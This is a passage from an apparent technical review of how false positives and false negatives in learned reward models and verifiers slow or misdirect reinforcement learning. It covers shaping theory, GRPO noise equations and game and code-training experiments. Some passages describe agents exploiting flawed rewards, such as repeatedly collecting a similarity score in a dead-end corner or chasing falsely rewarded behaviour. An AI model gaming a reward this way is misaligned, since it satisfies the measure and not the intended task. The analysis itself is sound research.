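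The researchers have since dropped the argument. The appendix to Huang and colleagues' 2024 paper repeats it almost unchanged, with trajectories in place of policies, but they label it deprecated, keep it only for reference, and warn that a reviewer found it problematic. The intuition that false rewards compete with true ones may still be right, but this theorem doesn't establish it.

### Do overestimates do more harm than underestimates?

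The 2024 paper replaces that theorem with an argument based on Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. Their method starts from a heuristic, h(s), which is a guess at the best return an agent could get from state s. It adds part of this guess to the reward and lowers the discount factor, so the agent can learn from short stretches of experience instead of whole episodes. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets the balance:

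new reward = r + (1 − λ) × γ × h(next state), new discount = λγ.

The task is unchanged at λ = 1, while at λ = 0 the agent looks only one step ahead and relies on the guess for everything beyond it.

Cheng and colleagues split the gap between the best possible return and the agent's return into two parts. The regret is the part that comes from not having solved the altered task. The bias is the part that comes from solving the altered task instead of the real one. The bias is at most (1 − λ)γ times the sum of two terms:

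- an **underestimate term**, which adds up V*(s) − h(s) along the path of the best policy, where V*(s) is the true best return from s;
- an **overestimate term**, which adds up h(s) − Ṽ*(s) along the path of the agent, where Ṽ*(s) is the best return from s in the altered task.

Both sums discount later steps, the first more heavily.

Huang and colleagues treat a vision-language reward as an estimate of how close the agent is to its goal. A false positive makes this estimate too high. For example, if the model wrongly accepts "pick up the key" as done, the agent is further from the goal than estimated because it still has to go back for the key. A false negative makes the estimate too low.

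A heuristic is pessimistic if every state has at least one action whose immediate reward, plus the discounted estimate for the next state, is no lower than the estimate for the current state. The overestimate term is then never positive, so the underestimate term alone limits the bias. A single overestimate can break this condition. The agent may then seek out states with inflated estimates and find more of them. Huang and colleagues conclude that there is no simple formula for how large the bias can become, and infer that false positives slow learning more than false negatives do.

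The argument does not fully support the conclusion. An upper limit on the gap is not a training time, and a policy can do much better than the limit suggests. The bias measures how well the altered task stands in for the real one, which would matter even with unlimited training. The regret covers how quickly the agent learns, but Huang and colleagues leave it to the learning algorithm and do not analyse it. The bias also disappears as λ approaches 1, so a developer can remove it by raising λ to 1 during training, whatever the errors in h.

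Underestimates increase the underestimate term. If the true value of a state is 0.6 and a missed reward leaves the guess at 0, the state adds 0.6 to that term before discounting. Pessimism removes the overestimate term, but the underestimate term can still be large. For example, a reward model that never gives a reward produces a guess of zero everywhere, which avoids overestimates but doesn't help the agent.

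The effect of an overestimate depends heavily on whether the best policy visits the overestimated state. Suppose a guess is 0.3 too high for a state ten steps into the episode, with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9. If the state is on both the agent's path and the best one, the error adds about 0.27 to the overestimate term and subtracts about 0.11 from the underestimate term, other values being equal. If the best policy never visits the state, the error still adds 0.27 but subtracts nothing. By this measure, the worst false positives are those for behaviour that a good solution would never include, such as falling off a cliff.

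The heuristic's effect depends on which states it ranks above others, so an error that is the same everywhere does no harm. Raising every guess by 0.3 breaks the pessimism condition if the guesses were already exact, but the constant cancels in the formulas for regret and bias, leaving their results unchanged.

A missed reward can also violate the pessimism condition. Suppose the guess for holding the key is 0.5 and the true value is 0.6, but the model misses every sign of progress in the squares that follow, so their guesses are 0. No action from the key then leads to anything worth 0.5 by the model's guesses, so the condition fails even though every guess is too low. Huang and colleagues' construction has the same problem because it sets h to zero in every state that isn't a sub-goal. Even with a perfect reward model, the guess drops to zero on the step after the agent takes the key, unless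 the next sub-goal is one step away.

Cheng and colleagues give an example in which two pessimistic heuristics lead to different outcomes. Their agent moves left or right along a chain of ten states, and the best policy always goes right. One heuristic was made from the returns of a random policy and the other from the returns of a short-sighted policy. Neither can overestimate, since no policy earns more than the best one, and both meet the pessimism condition. The agent found the best policy with the first heuristic even at λ = 0.5, but not with the second. The random policy had a lower return from the start state than the short-sighted policy, but its returns rose and fell along the chain in the same way as the true values.

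The worked examples are consistent with a narrower claim. An overestimate attracts the agent and so affects which states it visits next, while an underestimate gives it no such reason to return. Experiments are needed to determine whether this makes false positives worse than false negatives in practice.

### Rewards that cannot change the best policy

There is one kind of extra reward whose errors never change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, call it potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and the agent receives the change in potential at every step:

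extra reward = γ × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state).

Suppose the designer wrongly gives the dead-end corner a potential of 0.3 and every other square 0, with γ = 0.99. Stepping into the corner adds a reward of 0.297. Stepping out one step later adds −0.3, which is −0.297 when discounted to the time the agent stepped in. The round trip therefore adds nothing in total, however often the agent repeats it. All the intermediate potentials cancel in this way over a whole episode. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(start) remains, which is the same for every policy, so the extra reward cannot favour one policy over another.

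According to *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, this form is also necessary unless the designer knows more about the task, because any other reward added for moving between states may make a worse policy optimal. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of hand-written bonuses to the lack of this form.

A bad potential can still waste time. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial value estimates include the potentials. The same algebra applies to a critic's error δ. A wrong potential of 0.3 at the corner therefore has the same effect as starting the critic's estimate for the corner at 0.3. With a learning rate of 0.1, and nothing of value beyond the corner, the agent needs 33 visits before the estimate falls below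 0.01. During those visits the agent is in the wrong place, and the error spreads to the squares around the corner.

A good potential does not guarantee a gain. Cheng and colleagues point out that the learning algorithm still treats the task as long and explores accordingly, so their method also shortens the horizon. Shang and colleagues likewise find that an error can slow training even when it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

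In 2023 Huang and colleagues argued that learned rewards for following written instructions approximately have this form. The potential is the index of the sub-goal the agent has reached, and the reward is the increase in that index. Their proof assumes a perfect reward model and applies only to methods that learn solely from the current policy's experience.

The reward models in their experiments do not fit the potential-based formula, which deducts earlier reward when the agent loses progress. They use a similarity score, which is positive whenever a clip matches the instruction, even if the previous clip matched just as well. An agent can therefore stay in the corner and collect the score repeatedly, until it reaches any cap the designer has set. The reward is not cancelled at the end of the episode either, so an agent that has passed three instructions on false evidence keeps all the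 reward for them.

A model that estimates progress could supply a better potential. In one recording from Liang and colleagues, a robot carried a marker towards a pen holder and dropped it. Robometer's progress estimate rose during the approach and fell sharply after the drop, while RoboReward's stayed high. If a developer rewarded the robot for changes in Robometer's estimate, with the right discounting, the fall in the estimate would cancel most of the reward for the failed approach. With RoboReward's estimate, the robot would keep that reward for the time being.

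### False endings and stale labels

A reward model that detects success often also ends the episode. In DoorKey the game does this, but a physical robot has no built-in signal that the episode is over. When the reward model ends the episode, a false positive gives a reward and also cuts off the rest of the attempt. The critic's target at the end of an episode is r alone, with no estimate for a next state, so a false success worth 1 trains the critic to value the wrong final state as highly as the right one.

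When a false success ends the episode, the agent also never learns what it could have done next. A robot arm that picked up the wrong object can no longer put it down and pick up the right one. In the discounting example, the agent preferred the false reward only if it could not collect both rewards. A judge that ends the episode whenever it wrongly detects success makes collecting both impossible. The false reward is as large as the true one, so at γ = 0.95 a false success two steps away is worth 0.90, while a true success fifty steps away is worth 0.077.

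Liang and colleagues saw this on a real robot when they used reinforcement learning to improve a pretrained policy that moved the bowl successfully in 20% of trials. The reward model both supplied the reward and decided when each attempt ended. With Robometer as the reward model, success rose to 85% within 10,000 time steps, or about 45 minutes, and with RoboReward it reached 55%. The researchers attribute the difference to RoboReward giving top scores for the wrong object, which caused early resets and reinforced the mistake.

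In the two-stage task with the corn and the pot, a success signal in the first stage moved the robot on to the second, so a false signal sent it to put the lid on a pot with no corn. The robot reached 70% success with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the early endings, because RoboReward's grades from 1 to 5 also give less detailed feedback than Robometer's continuous estimate. Each success rate comes from only 20 trials. But despite RoboReward's many false positives, training with it did improve on the original policy in the simpler task.

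A false reward can continue to affect training after a developer corrects the reward model. Many agents save past steps in a buffer and train on batches drawn from it. In the procedure that Huang and colleagues describe, the program computes and saves the reward when the agent takes the step, so a later correction to the reward model does not change the saved rewards. Suppose the buffer holds 100 steps into the corner with the false reward of 0.1 and 100 newer ones with the correct reward of 0. Training on random batches pulls the critic's estimate towards 0.05, and the estimate stays too high until the old steps leave the buffer.

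How long that takes depends on the algorithm. Huang and colleagues used PPO, a common actor-critic method. PPO makes a few passes over recent experience and then replaces it, so stale rewards disappear quickly. Methods that reuse experience over a long period keep stale rewards much longer.

Cheng and colleagues avoid the problem by saving only the raw experience and recomputing the altered rewards in each round of training, so any correction applies to old steps as well as new ones. With a vision-language model, this would take storage for the video and computing time to run the model on it again.

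Relabelling the buffer leaves the actor and critic networks unchanged. If the critic has learned a value of 0.1 for the square beside the corner, it takes 22 more updates with the correct reward to bring the estimate below 0.01. The actor also keeps going there until the critic's errors turn negative and make those steps less likely.

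## How much longer does training take?

False positives add the most training time when success is rare. To measure the added time, we need to know how long sparse-reward learning takes with an error-free reward model.

### The cost of sparse rewards without errors

A reward can be sparse in two ways. It is spatially sparse if few actions earn it, and temporally sparse if it arrives only after a long sequence of actions. DoorKey's reward is both. *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) separates the two in a mathematical model of an agent chasing a target. The agent chooses a series of velocities, and its reward is a fixed formula, with no errors, that depends almost entirely on how close it ends up to the target.

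The agent adds random variation to its movements, so it sometimes hits the target by luck. It learns at a rate proportional to the probability of a hit. Let d be the distance between the agent's average end point and the target, divided by the target's effective size, which increases with the random variation. Then d² shrinks at a rate proportional to d² × e^(−d²/2).

Because of the exponential in Vastola and Rajan's formula, training time rises steeply with the agent's starting distance from the target. An agent that starts 4 units away takes about 46 times as long to get within 0.1 units of the target as one that starts 2 units away. Starting 6 units away takes roughly 8,700 times as long as starting 4 units away.

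Splitting the episode into more time steps has little effect on how long the agent takes to find the target. The agent first learns to reach the target by any path and then straightens the path, and this second phase is comparatively short.

A curriculum adjusts the difficulty to the agent's current ability. In this model, the agent explores more widely when it is far from the target and less as it gets closer. Training time then grows with roughly the cube of the distance instead of exponentially, so starting 6 units away takes about three times as long as starting 4 units away. A similar effect can arise without a designed curriculum when the target's position varies between episodes, because the agent's weights temporarily move away from their best values, which spreads out its end points and produces more hits.

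The model is much simpler than DoorKey. Its agent chooses all its velocities in advance, with separate parameters for each time step. In DoorKey, the agent reacts to what it sees and must get the key before the door, so temporal sparsity may slow training more there. The model also uses average updates, which ignore random variation between episodes.

### A model of random errors under GRPO

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives how random verifier errors change the speed of GRPO training for language models that receive a pass or fail for each response. The verifier can be learned or programmed, as long as its errors are random.

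The simplest version has one prompt, with a share u of good responses and a share b = 1 − u of bad ones. The verifier's quality affects training mainly through Youden's J, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate (TPR − FPR).

J is −1 for a verifier that is always wrong and 0 for any verifier that accepts good and bad responses equally often, whether it accepts responses at random or accepts all of them. Very different verifiers can have the same J. A verifier that accepts 30% of good responses and no bad ones has a J of 0.3, as does one that accepts all good responses and 70% of bad ones.

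The derivation has four steps:

1. The average reward is q = TPR × u + FPR × b, which simplifies to FPR + J × u.
2. Each reward is 0 or 1, so the standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)).
3. GRPO subtracts q from each reward and divides by σ. A good response earns TPR on average, so its average advantage is (TPR − q)/σ = J × b/σ. A bad response earns FPR on average, so its average advantage is (FPR − q)/σ = −J × u/σ. The gap between them is J/σ.
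4. The policy has a score that sets b. Training lowers this score at a rate proportional to b × u × J/σ, and a small change in the score changes b by b × u times as much.

Multiplying these together gives the rate of change of the bad share:

db/dt = −η × (J/σ) × b² × u²,

where η is the learning rate and t counts updates.

Suppose 10% of responses are good. With a perfect verifier, σ is 0.30 and the gap in advantage is 3.3. If the verifier also accepts 10% of bad responses, J falls to 0.9, σ rises to 0.39 and the gap falls to 2.3. Training at that point is about 1.45 times slower, whereas the fall in J alone would make it 1.11 times slower.

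Rad and colleagues extend the equation to many kinds of good and bad responses. This adds a factor to the rate that is smaller when the responses are spread over more kinds, so training is slower. Random errors don't change the path that the shares follow, and at any point on that path they slow training by the same factor as in the two-type model.

### Three regimes

The sign of J determines the direction of learning, since every other factor in the equation is positive:

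- If J is above 0, the bad share falls towards 0.
- If J is 0, the average update is zero, and the policy only drifts at random.
- If J is below 0, the bad share rises towards 1.

Under this equation, training with any positive J therefore ends at the same point as training with a perfect verifier. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate".

Late in training, when few bad responses remain, false negatives slow progress more than false positives do. Without false negatives, the share of bad responses after t updates shrinks in proportion to 1/t², even if the verifier has false positives, but false negatives slow this to 1/t. Cutting the share from 1% to 0.1% then requires the total number of updates to grow about tenfold, compared with about 3.2-fold without false negatives.

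The difference comes from σ. Without false negatives, nearly every response earns a reward by this stage, so σ is small and GRPO magnifies the penalty for each remaining failure. False negatives keep the rewards varied, so σ stays large. False positives matter little here because there are few bad responses left to accept.

### Testing the boundary at J = 0

To test the boundary, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. They used 10,239 training problems and 594 validation problems, with eight responses per group and no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. They checked each program with unit tests, then flipped some of the pass/fail results at random. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 updates per run. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

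| J | FPR | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Accuracy changed in the direction the model predicts in every row. It rose when J was positive, barely changed when J was 0 and collapsed when J was negative. The two runs at J = 0.3 had different results, which is relevant to whether false positives are worse than false negatives.

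The predicted and observed speeds match less well. At the average starting success rate, the equation predicts that learning at J = −0.1 is about 15 times slower than error-free learning, and slower still as good responses become rare. Yet the policy lost nearly all its accuracy in the time that error-free training took to gain 8 percentage points. Rad and colleagues suggest, as a partial explanation, that as the policy got worse, it may have written longer responses that exceeded the length limit. These automatically scored zero, which may have added false negatives and lowered J further.

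The experiment also doesn't show that the runs with positive J would end at the same accuracy. After 1,410 updates, training at J = 0.7 had produced only about 73% of the gain from error-free training. Rad and colleagues take no position on what would happen with unlimited training.

### When success is rare

Rad and colleagues summarise the slowdown as 1/J, so a verifier with J = 0.5 would double the training time. This is correct if half the responses are good and both error rates are 25%. But the formula leaves out σ, which adds a further factor, as Gupta and Joshi also note. With the same verifier and 1 good response in 1,000, training would take about 27 times as long according to the full equation.

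The rest of this calculation applies their equation to rare successes. First, suppose the verifier has false positives but no false negatives. Compared with a perfect verifier, the speed changes by a factor of

J × √(u(1 − u)) / √(q(1 − q)).

Without false negatives, 1 − q equals J × (1 − u), and u/q is the verifier's precision, so the factor simplifies to √(J × precision). At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, GRPO training is then about 3.3 times slower with an FPR of 1% and 10.6 times slower with an FPR of 10%.

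Training is slowest at the start and speeds up as precision rises, so the total delay is smaller than the initial slowdown. To find it, rewrite the equation for the good share, u. With a perfect verifier, σ = √(u(1 − u)), so

du/dt = η × u^1.5 × (1 − u)^1.5 ≈ η × u^1.5.

The approximation holds because 1 − u is close to 1 when success is rare. Now fix the FPR at some value f. While u is much smaller than f, almost all rewards are false positives. The average reward q is then close to f, and σ is close to √(f(1 − f)), which does not depend on u. This gives

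du/dt ≈ η × √((1 − f)/f) × u².

At f = 10%, the square root is 3. Integrating both equations from a starting share u₀ to a final share u₁ gives the number of updates:

- **perfect verifier:** 2 × (1/√u₀ − 1/√u₁) / η
- **FPR of 10%:** (1/u₀ − 1/u₁) / (3η)

From u₀ = 0.001 to u₁ = 0.1, the two training times are 57/η and 330/η, so training takes about 5.8 times as long. From u₀ = 0.00001, they are 626/η and 33,330/η, or about 53 times as long. The approximation is least accurate near u = 0.1, where u is as large as the FPR, but u is in that range for only a small part of training. Without any approximations, the ratios are 5.9 and 53.

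False negatives have a much smaller effect when success is rare. With a false-negative rate of 10% and no false positives, J is 0.9, q is 0.9u, and σ is approximately √(0.9u), which shrinks along with u. J/σ is then about √(0.9/u), compared with √(1/u) when the reward model makes no errors, so training takes 1/√0.9 times as long, or about 5% longer.

The table gives the training time as a multiple of the error-free time, using the full equation.

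| Rise in success rate | FPR 1% | FPR 10% | False-negative rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% to 10% | 16 | 53 | 1.05 |
| 0.1% to 10% | 2.1 | 5.9 | 1.05 |
| 10% to 50% | 1.03 | 1.2 | 1.07 |

A false-positive rate that hardly matters at a 10% success rate can therefore dominate training time at 0.001%, because GRPO divides by σ. If successes are rare and the verifier is perfect, σ is small, so each success gets a large advantage, about 32 at a success rate of 1 in 1,000. False positives make rewards common and raise σ, which cuts that advantage to about 3.

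Some variants of GRPO, such as Dr. GRPO, don't divide by the standard deviation. Their speed is exactly proportional to J, so an FPR of 10% adds only 11% to training time at any success rate. But they don't magnify rare successes, so their progress scales as u² even with a perfect verifier. Actor-critic agents like the one in DoorKey don't compare groups of responses, so these multiples don't apply directly to them.

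### What happens in a group of eight

The equation assumes that σ is the true standard deviation of the rewards. This is accurate only for very large groups, but many developers use groups of eight. The table shows what to expect in 1,000 groups of that size at a success rate of 1 in 1,000.

| Out of 1,000 groups | Perfect verifier | FPR of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Contain a good response | 8 | 8 |
| Contain a false positive | 0 | 569 |
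| Change the policy | 8 | 573 |

The first number comes from 1 − 0.999⁸ = 0.8%. For the second, the chance that a response is both bad and accepted is 0.999 × 0.1 = 0.0999, so the share of groups with at least one false positive is 1 − (1 − 0.0999)⁸, or about 57%. With the imperfect verifier, 565 of the 573 groups that change the policy contain no good response.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give an exact formula for the update from one group. If the verifier accepts k of G responses, the update is

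√(k(G − k)) / G × (average direction of accepted responses − average direction of rejected responses).

The direction of a response is the change in the network's weights that makes the response more likely. The multiplier is largest, at 0.5, when the verifier accepts half of the responses. When it accepts one of eight, the multiplier is √7/8, or about 0.33.

This formula greatly reduces the estimated delay. A lone success in a group of eight has an advantage of √7, or about 2.6, instead of the 32 it would have in a very large group, so the small group loses most of the magnification even when the verifier makes no errors. At a success rate of 0.001, an FPR of 10% reduces the average update towards good responses by a factor of about 1.26. Raising the success rate from 0.001 to 0.1 would take roughly 1.25 times as long, instead of six times as long.

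The sixfold delay applies only to much larger groups. Bay and Yearick calculate that a group needs 42 responses to achieve 90% of the large-group update at a success rate of 5%. At 0.1%, their approximate formula gives about 1,250, which they say is an underestimate at such extreme rates. Large groups use more responses per update, so the number of updates does not measure sample efficiency when group sizes differ.

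### Noise in the updates

The average update omits much of the harm that false positives cause in small groups. If errors are random, each bad response in a group has the same chance of a false reward, so the pushes towards different wrong answers cancel out on average, but not over a limited number of groups.

As a rough estimate, suppose every update has the same length, the 8 updates from groups with a good response all point the same way, and the other 565 point in unrelated directions. The good updates then add up to 8 lengths, and the others to about √565, or 24. The good updates' total grows in proportion to the number of groups, but the noise grows only with its square root, so the two would become equal after about 9,000 groups, or 72,000 responses. With the perfect verifier, there would be no noise from false positives.

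In about 52% of the groups with a good response, the verifier also accepts at least one of the seven bad responses, so the update reinforces both right and wrong answers. The appendix of *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that updates are noisy when successes are scarce, even if the verifier makes no errors. A group with one success has no other correct examples to average it with.

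Groups without signal are common in practice. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Qwen3.5-9B was trained on school mathematics problems with groups of four answers per problem, and a program checked the answers. Of 800 logged groups, 55% contained only failures and 14.5% only successes. After 200 updates, the model solved 28.4% of the test problems, only slightly more than the 25.5% before training. With groups of eight, it solved 81.7% after the same number of updates.

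False positives give some of these silent groups a misleading training signal. This also weakens DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups whose rewards are all the same and samples more. In the example above, every group that DAPO keeps contains a good response if the verifier is perfect, but only about 1.4% do if the FPR is 10%.

### Limits of "slower but same destination"

**Fixed budgets.** If training stops after a set number of updates, slower learning produces a worse policy, even if more training would have closed the gap. Plesner and colleagues found that this loss can be small. They trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and, with a fixed probability, inverted all the rewards in a group. When they inverted 30% of groups (J = 0.4), the average unit-test score late in training was 2.0 percentage points below the 89.0% reached with error-free rewards. At 40% of groups, the score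 fell substantially.

This test was easier than sparse-reward training with false positives for two reasons. The model already scored 48.7% before training, and the experiment could not produce a group in which one failure earns a reward and seven equally bad ones do not. If all eight responses fail every test, inverting their rewards gives them all the same reward, so the group still produces no update.

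Inverting a whole group also reverses the signs of its advantages without changing their size. The average update is therefore proportional to J, with no extra loss from σ. Plesner and colleagues add that clipping, which limits how far one update can move the policy, can break this proportionality. Rad and colleagues find that clipping does not affect the main term of their equation, but their result holds only for very small updates.

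Developers often add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from where it started. Training settles where the pull of the reward balances this penalty. Random errors weaken the pull, so the policy ends up closer to where it started. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that the final success rate is strictly lower with random errors than without them, however long training lasts.

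In their idealised model, the final success rate satisfies

log-odds at the end = log-odds at the start + J / (β × σ),

where the log-odds are log(u/(1 − u)), β is the strength of the penalty and σ is the standard deviation at the end. Take a starting success rate of 10% and a strong penalty of β = 1. Training settles at a success rate of 45% with a perfect verifier, but 40% with an FPR of 10%. The policy still improves on its starting point whenever J is positive. In Rad and colleagues' version of the model, the balance point approaches perfect accuracy as the penalty shrinks to zero.

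**No initial success.** If u is 0, the equation gives a rate of change of 0 for any verifier, because there is no good response to reinforce. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run on a task far beyond the model's ability. Every response failed, and the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 updates. A verifier with a 10% FPR would have given an average reward of about 0.1. If the responses were in groups of eight, more than half of the groups would have changed the policy. The run would have looked active even though it had no correct answers to learn from.

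More training may not help if the starting model never succeeds at the task. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four training methods on a task that the starting model could not solve. None of them ever earned a reward, even though two ran about five times longer than the others. All four solved a version of the task on which the starting model succeeded about 20% of the time.

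Starting with a different reward can sometimes make a task learnable. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a programming task on which training with a strict pass-or-fail reward failed. When the researchers instead began by giving partial credit for each unit test a program passed, the model's full-pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 updates, but it then had some complete successes to learn from. After they switched to the strict reward, the model learned to solve nearly all the problems.

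If TPR and FPR change during training, the equation still gives the direction of learning at each moment, but Rad and colleagues tested only fixed rates. If J falls to 0, progress stops, and if J becomes negative, the policy gets worse.

A verifier can also become less useful for training while J stays positive. In the earlier example, the judge's precision rose while its J fell from 0.68 to 0.17. By the √(J × precision) formula, training with that judge is about 1.5 times slower than with a perfect judge at the start and 2.7 times slower at the end.

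The equation also assumes that every wrong response has the same chance of being accepted. If the verifier always accepts one kind of wrong response, that kind receives at least as much reward as a correct response. A positive J then no longer guarantees that the policy will stop producing it.

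## What have experiments measured, and are false positives worse than false negatives?

The equations for training time describe simplified learners. Experiments with game agents and language models show how much false positives slow training in practice, and a few also compare false positives with false negatives.

### False rewards in *Montezuma's Revenge*

In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested false positives in three rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* (A1, A2 and B3) by rewarding agents for behaviour that only partly matched a written instruction. In A2, for example, the instructions send the agent down a ladder, along a conveyor belt, across a rope and over a skull to reach a key, then back to a door near the start. Earlier experiments had corrupted rewards in other ways, such as reversing their sign or delaying them.

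The agents learned with PPO and also received an intrinsic reward. For each room and each type of reward, the researchers trained ten agents with different random seeds, for up to 20 million frames each.

To control the errors, they simulated the reward model with a program that compared the agent's actions and positions with a set of target routes. The program followed one of three rules:

- The exact rule gave a reward of 1 when the agent matched an instruction fully and in the right order.
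- The partial-match rule also gave 0.5 when the agent matched only part of an instruction.
- The any-order rule rewarded partial matches too, and let the agent collect rewards for later instructions before it had followed the earlier ones.

Other agents trained with a learned reward model, which the researchers had fine-tuned on 5,000 three-second clips of human play.

The area under the learning curve was the number of wins divided by the number of training episodes, so a score of 0.55 means the agent won 55% of its training episodes. Training stopped after 1,500 wins. A run that never reached the goal scored zero.

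| Reward added to the game's own | A1 | A2 | B3 | Average | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic reward only | 0.201 | 0.633 | 0.817 | 0.550 | 100% |
| Intrinsic + exact rule | 0.433 | 0.571 | 0.821 | 0.608 | 100% |
| Intrinsic + partial-match rule | 0.225 | 0.165 | 0.161 | 0.183 | 73% |
| Intrinsic + any-order rule | 0.152 | 0 | 0 | 0.051 | 17% |
| Intrinsic + learned model | 0.174 | 0 | 0.033 | 0.069 | 17% |

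The exact rule is the cleanest comparison because only the false positives differ. Rewarding partial matches cut the average from 0.608 to 0.183, and ignoring the order cut it to 0.051. The false rewards made the good policy harder to find, but they did not make a failing policy the best one, because a full match still earned more in total than a partial one.

In A2, agents under the any-order rule kept pursuing the reward for the last instruction, to walk left to the door. The door is close to the start but doesn't open without the key. None of the ten agents escaped the room, even though the intrinsic reward encouraged them to explore.

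The averages combine two kinds of harm. In B3, every agent under the partial-match rule reached the goal, but succeeded in only about a fifth as many episodes as an agent with exact rewards. In A1, five of the ten agents never reached the goal. Since those runs scored zero, the other five must have averaged about 0.45, as good as the result with exact rewards. The learned model had a similar effect in A1, where the four successful runs out of ten averaged about 0.44. In that room, false positives seem to have kept some agents from ever reaching the goal and harmed the others very little.

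Exact rewards clearly helped only in A1, which Huang and colleagues describe as the easiest of the three rooms. The rewards more than doubled the score there, which accounts for their entire lead in the average. They made no real difference in B3. In A2 they slowed learning slightly, because agents with only the intrinsic reward found a shortcut, jumping straight from the start to the rope, while the others followed the instructions and went round by the ladder and the conveyor belt.

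The study does not report how often partial matches earned a reward, so its results cannot be used to estimate the effect of a given false-positive rate. The learned model's errors during training are also unknown, but probably included false negatives.

### Is a missing reward less harmful than a false one?

In their 2024 paper, Huang and colleagues reprint the 2023 averages and use them to argue that false positives are worse than false negatives. They compare an agent with only the intrinsic reward to one whose reward model misses every success. The agent with only the intrinsic reward scored 0.550, while the agents whose reward models gave false positives for partial matches scored 0.183 and 0.051.

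Another test from 2023 supports the same conclusion. When Huang and colleagues removed intermediate steps from the instructions, agents no longer earned rewards for those steps, but they learned about as quickly as before. When the researchers instead removed one kind of detail throughout, such as which actions to take, agents learned more slowly and less consistently. Instructions without actions are easier to satisfy by accident, so this change probably added false positives.

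The argument depends heavily on the intrinsic reward. PPO alone never reached the goal in any room. Adding only the exact rule let all ten agents reach it in A2, the only room with results for this combination. For these agents, missing every reward from the rule would have meant never reaching the goal. False negatives did little harm in the 2023 study because the intrinsic reward gave the agents another way to find the goal. The study includes no test of false positives without the intrinsic reward, so it cannot show which error is worse for an agent that explores poorly.

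### Similarity rewards in three games

In their 2024 experiments, Huang and colleagues compared rewards from real vision-language models, including all the errors of similarity scores, with an intrinsic reward called DEIR. The agents had 1 million frames in Minigrid and Crafter and 8 million in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The reported scores combine the success rates on the separate instructions using a geometric mean, so an agent cannot make up for failing most instructions by doing very well on one.

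| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Intrinsic | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity, latest frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Similarity, recent play | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Similarity, latest frame + intrinsic | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Similarity, recent play + intrinsic | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

Averaged over the three games, agents with only similarity rewards scored 41% to 49% lower than agents with the intrinsic reward. They also scored lower than agents with no extra reward, though only very slightly in *Montezuma's Revenge*. In Minigrid, adding similarity rewards to the intrinsic reward cut the score from 55.5 to 17.3 or 30.9, so exploration did not offset the harm.

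The table doesn't show how much of the damage came from false positives. In Minigrid, the reward models also made many false negatives. In Crafter, the walkthrough was also a problem, because it gave a fixed series of steps to a diamond and didn't cover what to do when a zombie attacked. No agent that followed it beat plain PPO, whichever reward model scored its progress.

The results from *Montezuma's Revenge* provide little evidence either way. Mastering the full game takes about a billion frames, more than a hundred times the training budget, so all the agents were still near the beginning.

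### Adding false rewards and removing true ones

To separate the two kinds of error, Huang and colleagues programmed a reward model with the locations of the sub-goals. In the false-negative version, they removed the reward from x% of the rewarded states. In the false-positive version, they kept every true reward and added a reward of 0.1 at places covering x% of the map. The agent could collect each false reward only once. False positives lowered the final score more than false negatives did, but the researchers show this in a chart and do not state the size of the difference.

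The same percentage means very different numbers of errors in the two versions. Suppose the map has 1,000 locations, 10 of which are sub-goals worth 1 each, and x is 20.

| | False-negative version | False-positive version |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-goals that earn a reward | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Other locations that earn a reward | 0 of 990 | 198 of 990 |
| Errors | 2 | 198 |
| Precision | 100% | 5% |
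| Youden's J | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The two versions have matching error rates and the same J, but the false-positive version has 99 times as many errors. Even at 0.1 each, its false rewards total 19.8, almost twice the total reward for all ten sub-goals. The false-negative version removes only 2 from the total reward.

This comparison is still useful, because a real reward model also judges far more failures than successes early in training. For a sparse-reward game, the test suggests choosing a model with a 20% false-negative rate over one with a 20% false-positive rate. It does not show that one false reward does more harm than one missing reward. Testing that would require removing two true rewards and adding false rewards with the same total, such as twenty worth 0.1 each.

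The test may also understate the harm, because its false rewards could not be collected repeatedly, whereas a similarity score can reward the same behaviour over many consecutive steps. But Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose extremely sparse tasks, which may exaggerate the effect of false positives. They still designed their remedy to accept more false negatives in exchange for fewer false positives.

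### Random errors in language-model training

The programming experiment by Rad and colleagues, which flipped test results at random, includes two settings with the same J of 0.3. One had a false-negative rate of 70% and no false positives, and the other had a false-positive rate of 70% and no false negatives. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training. After training, it solved 16.0% with the false negatives, 14.6% with the false positives, and 20.8% with error-free rewards. The gain was therefore 3.2 percentage points with false negatives and 1.8 with false positives, a difference of about eight of the 594 problems.

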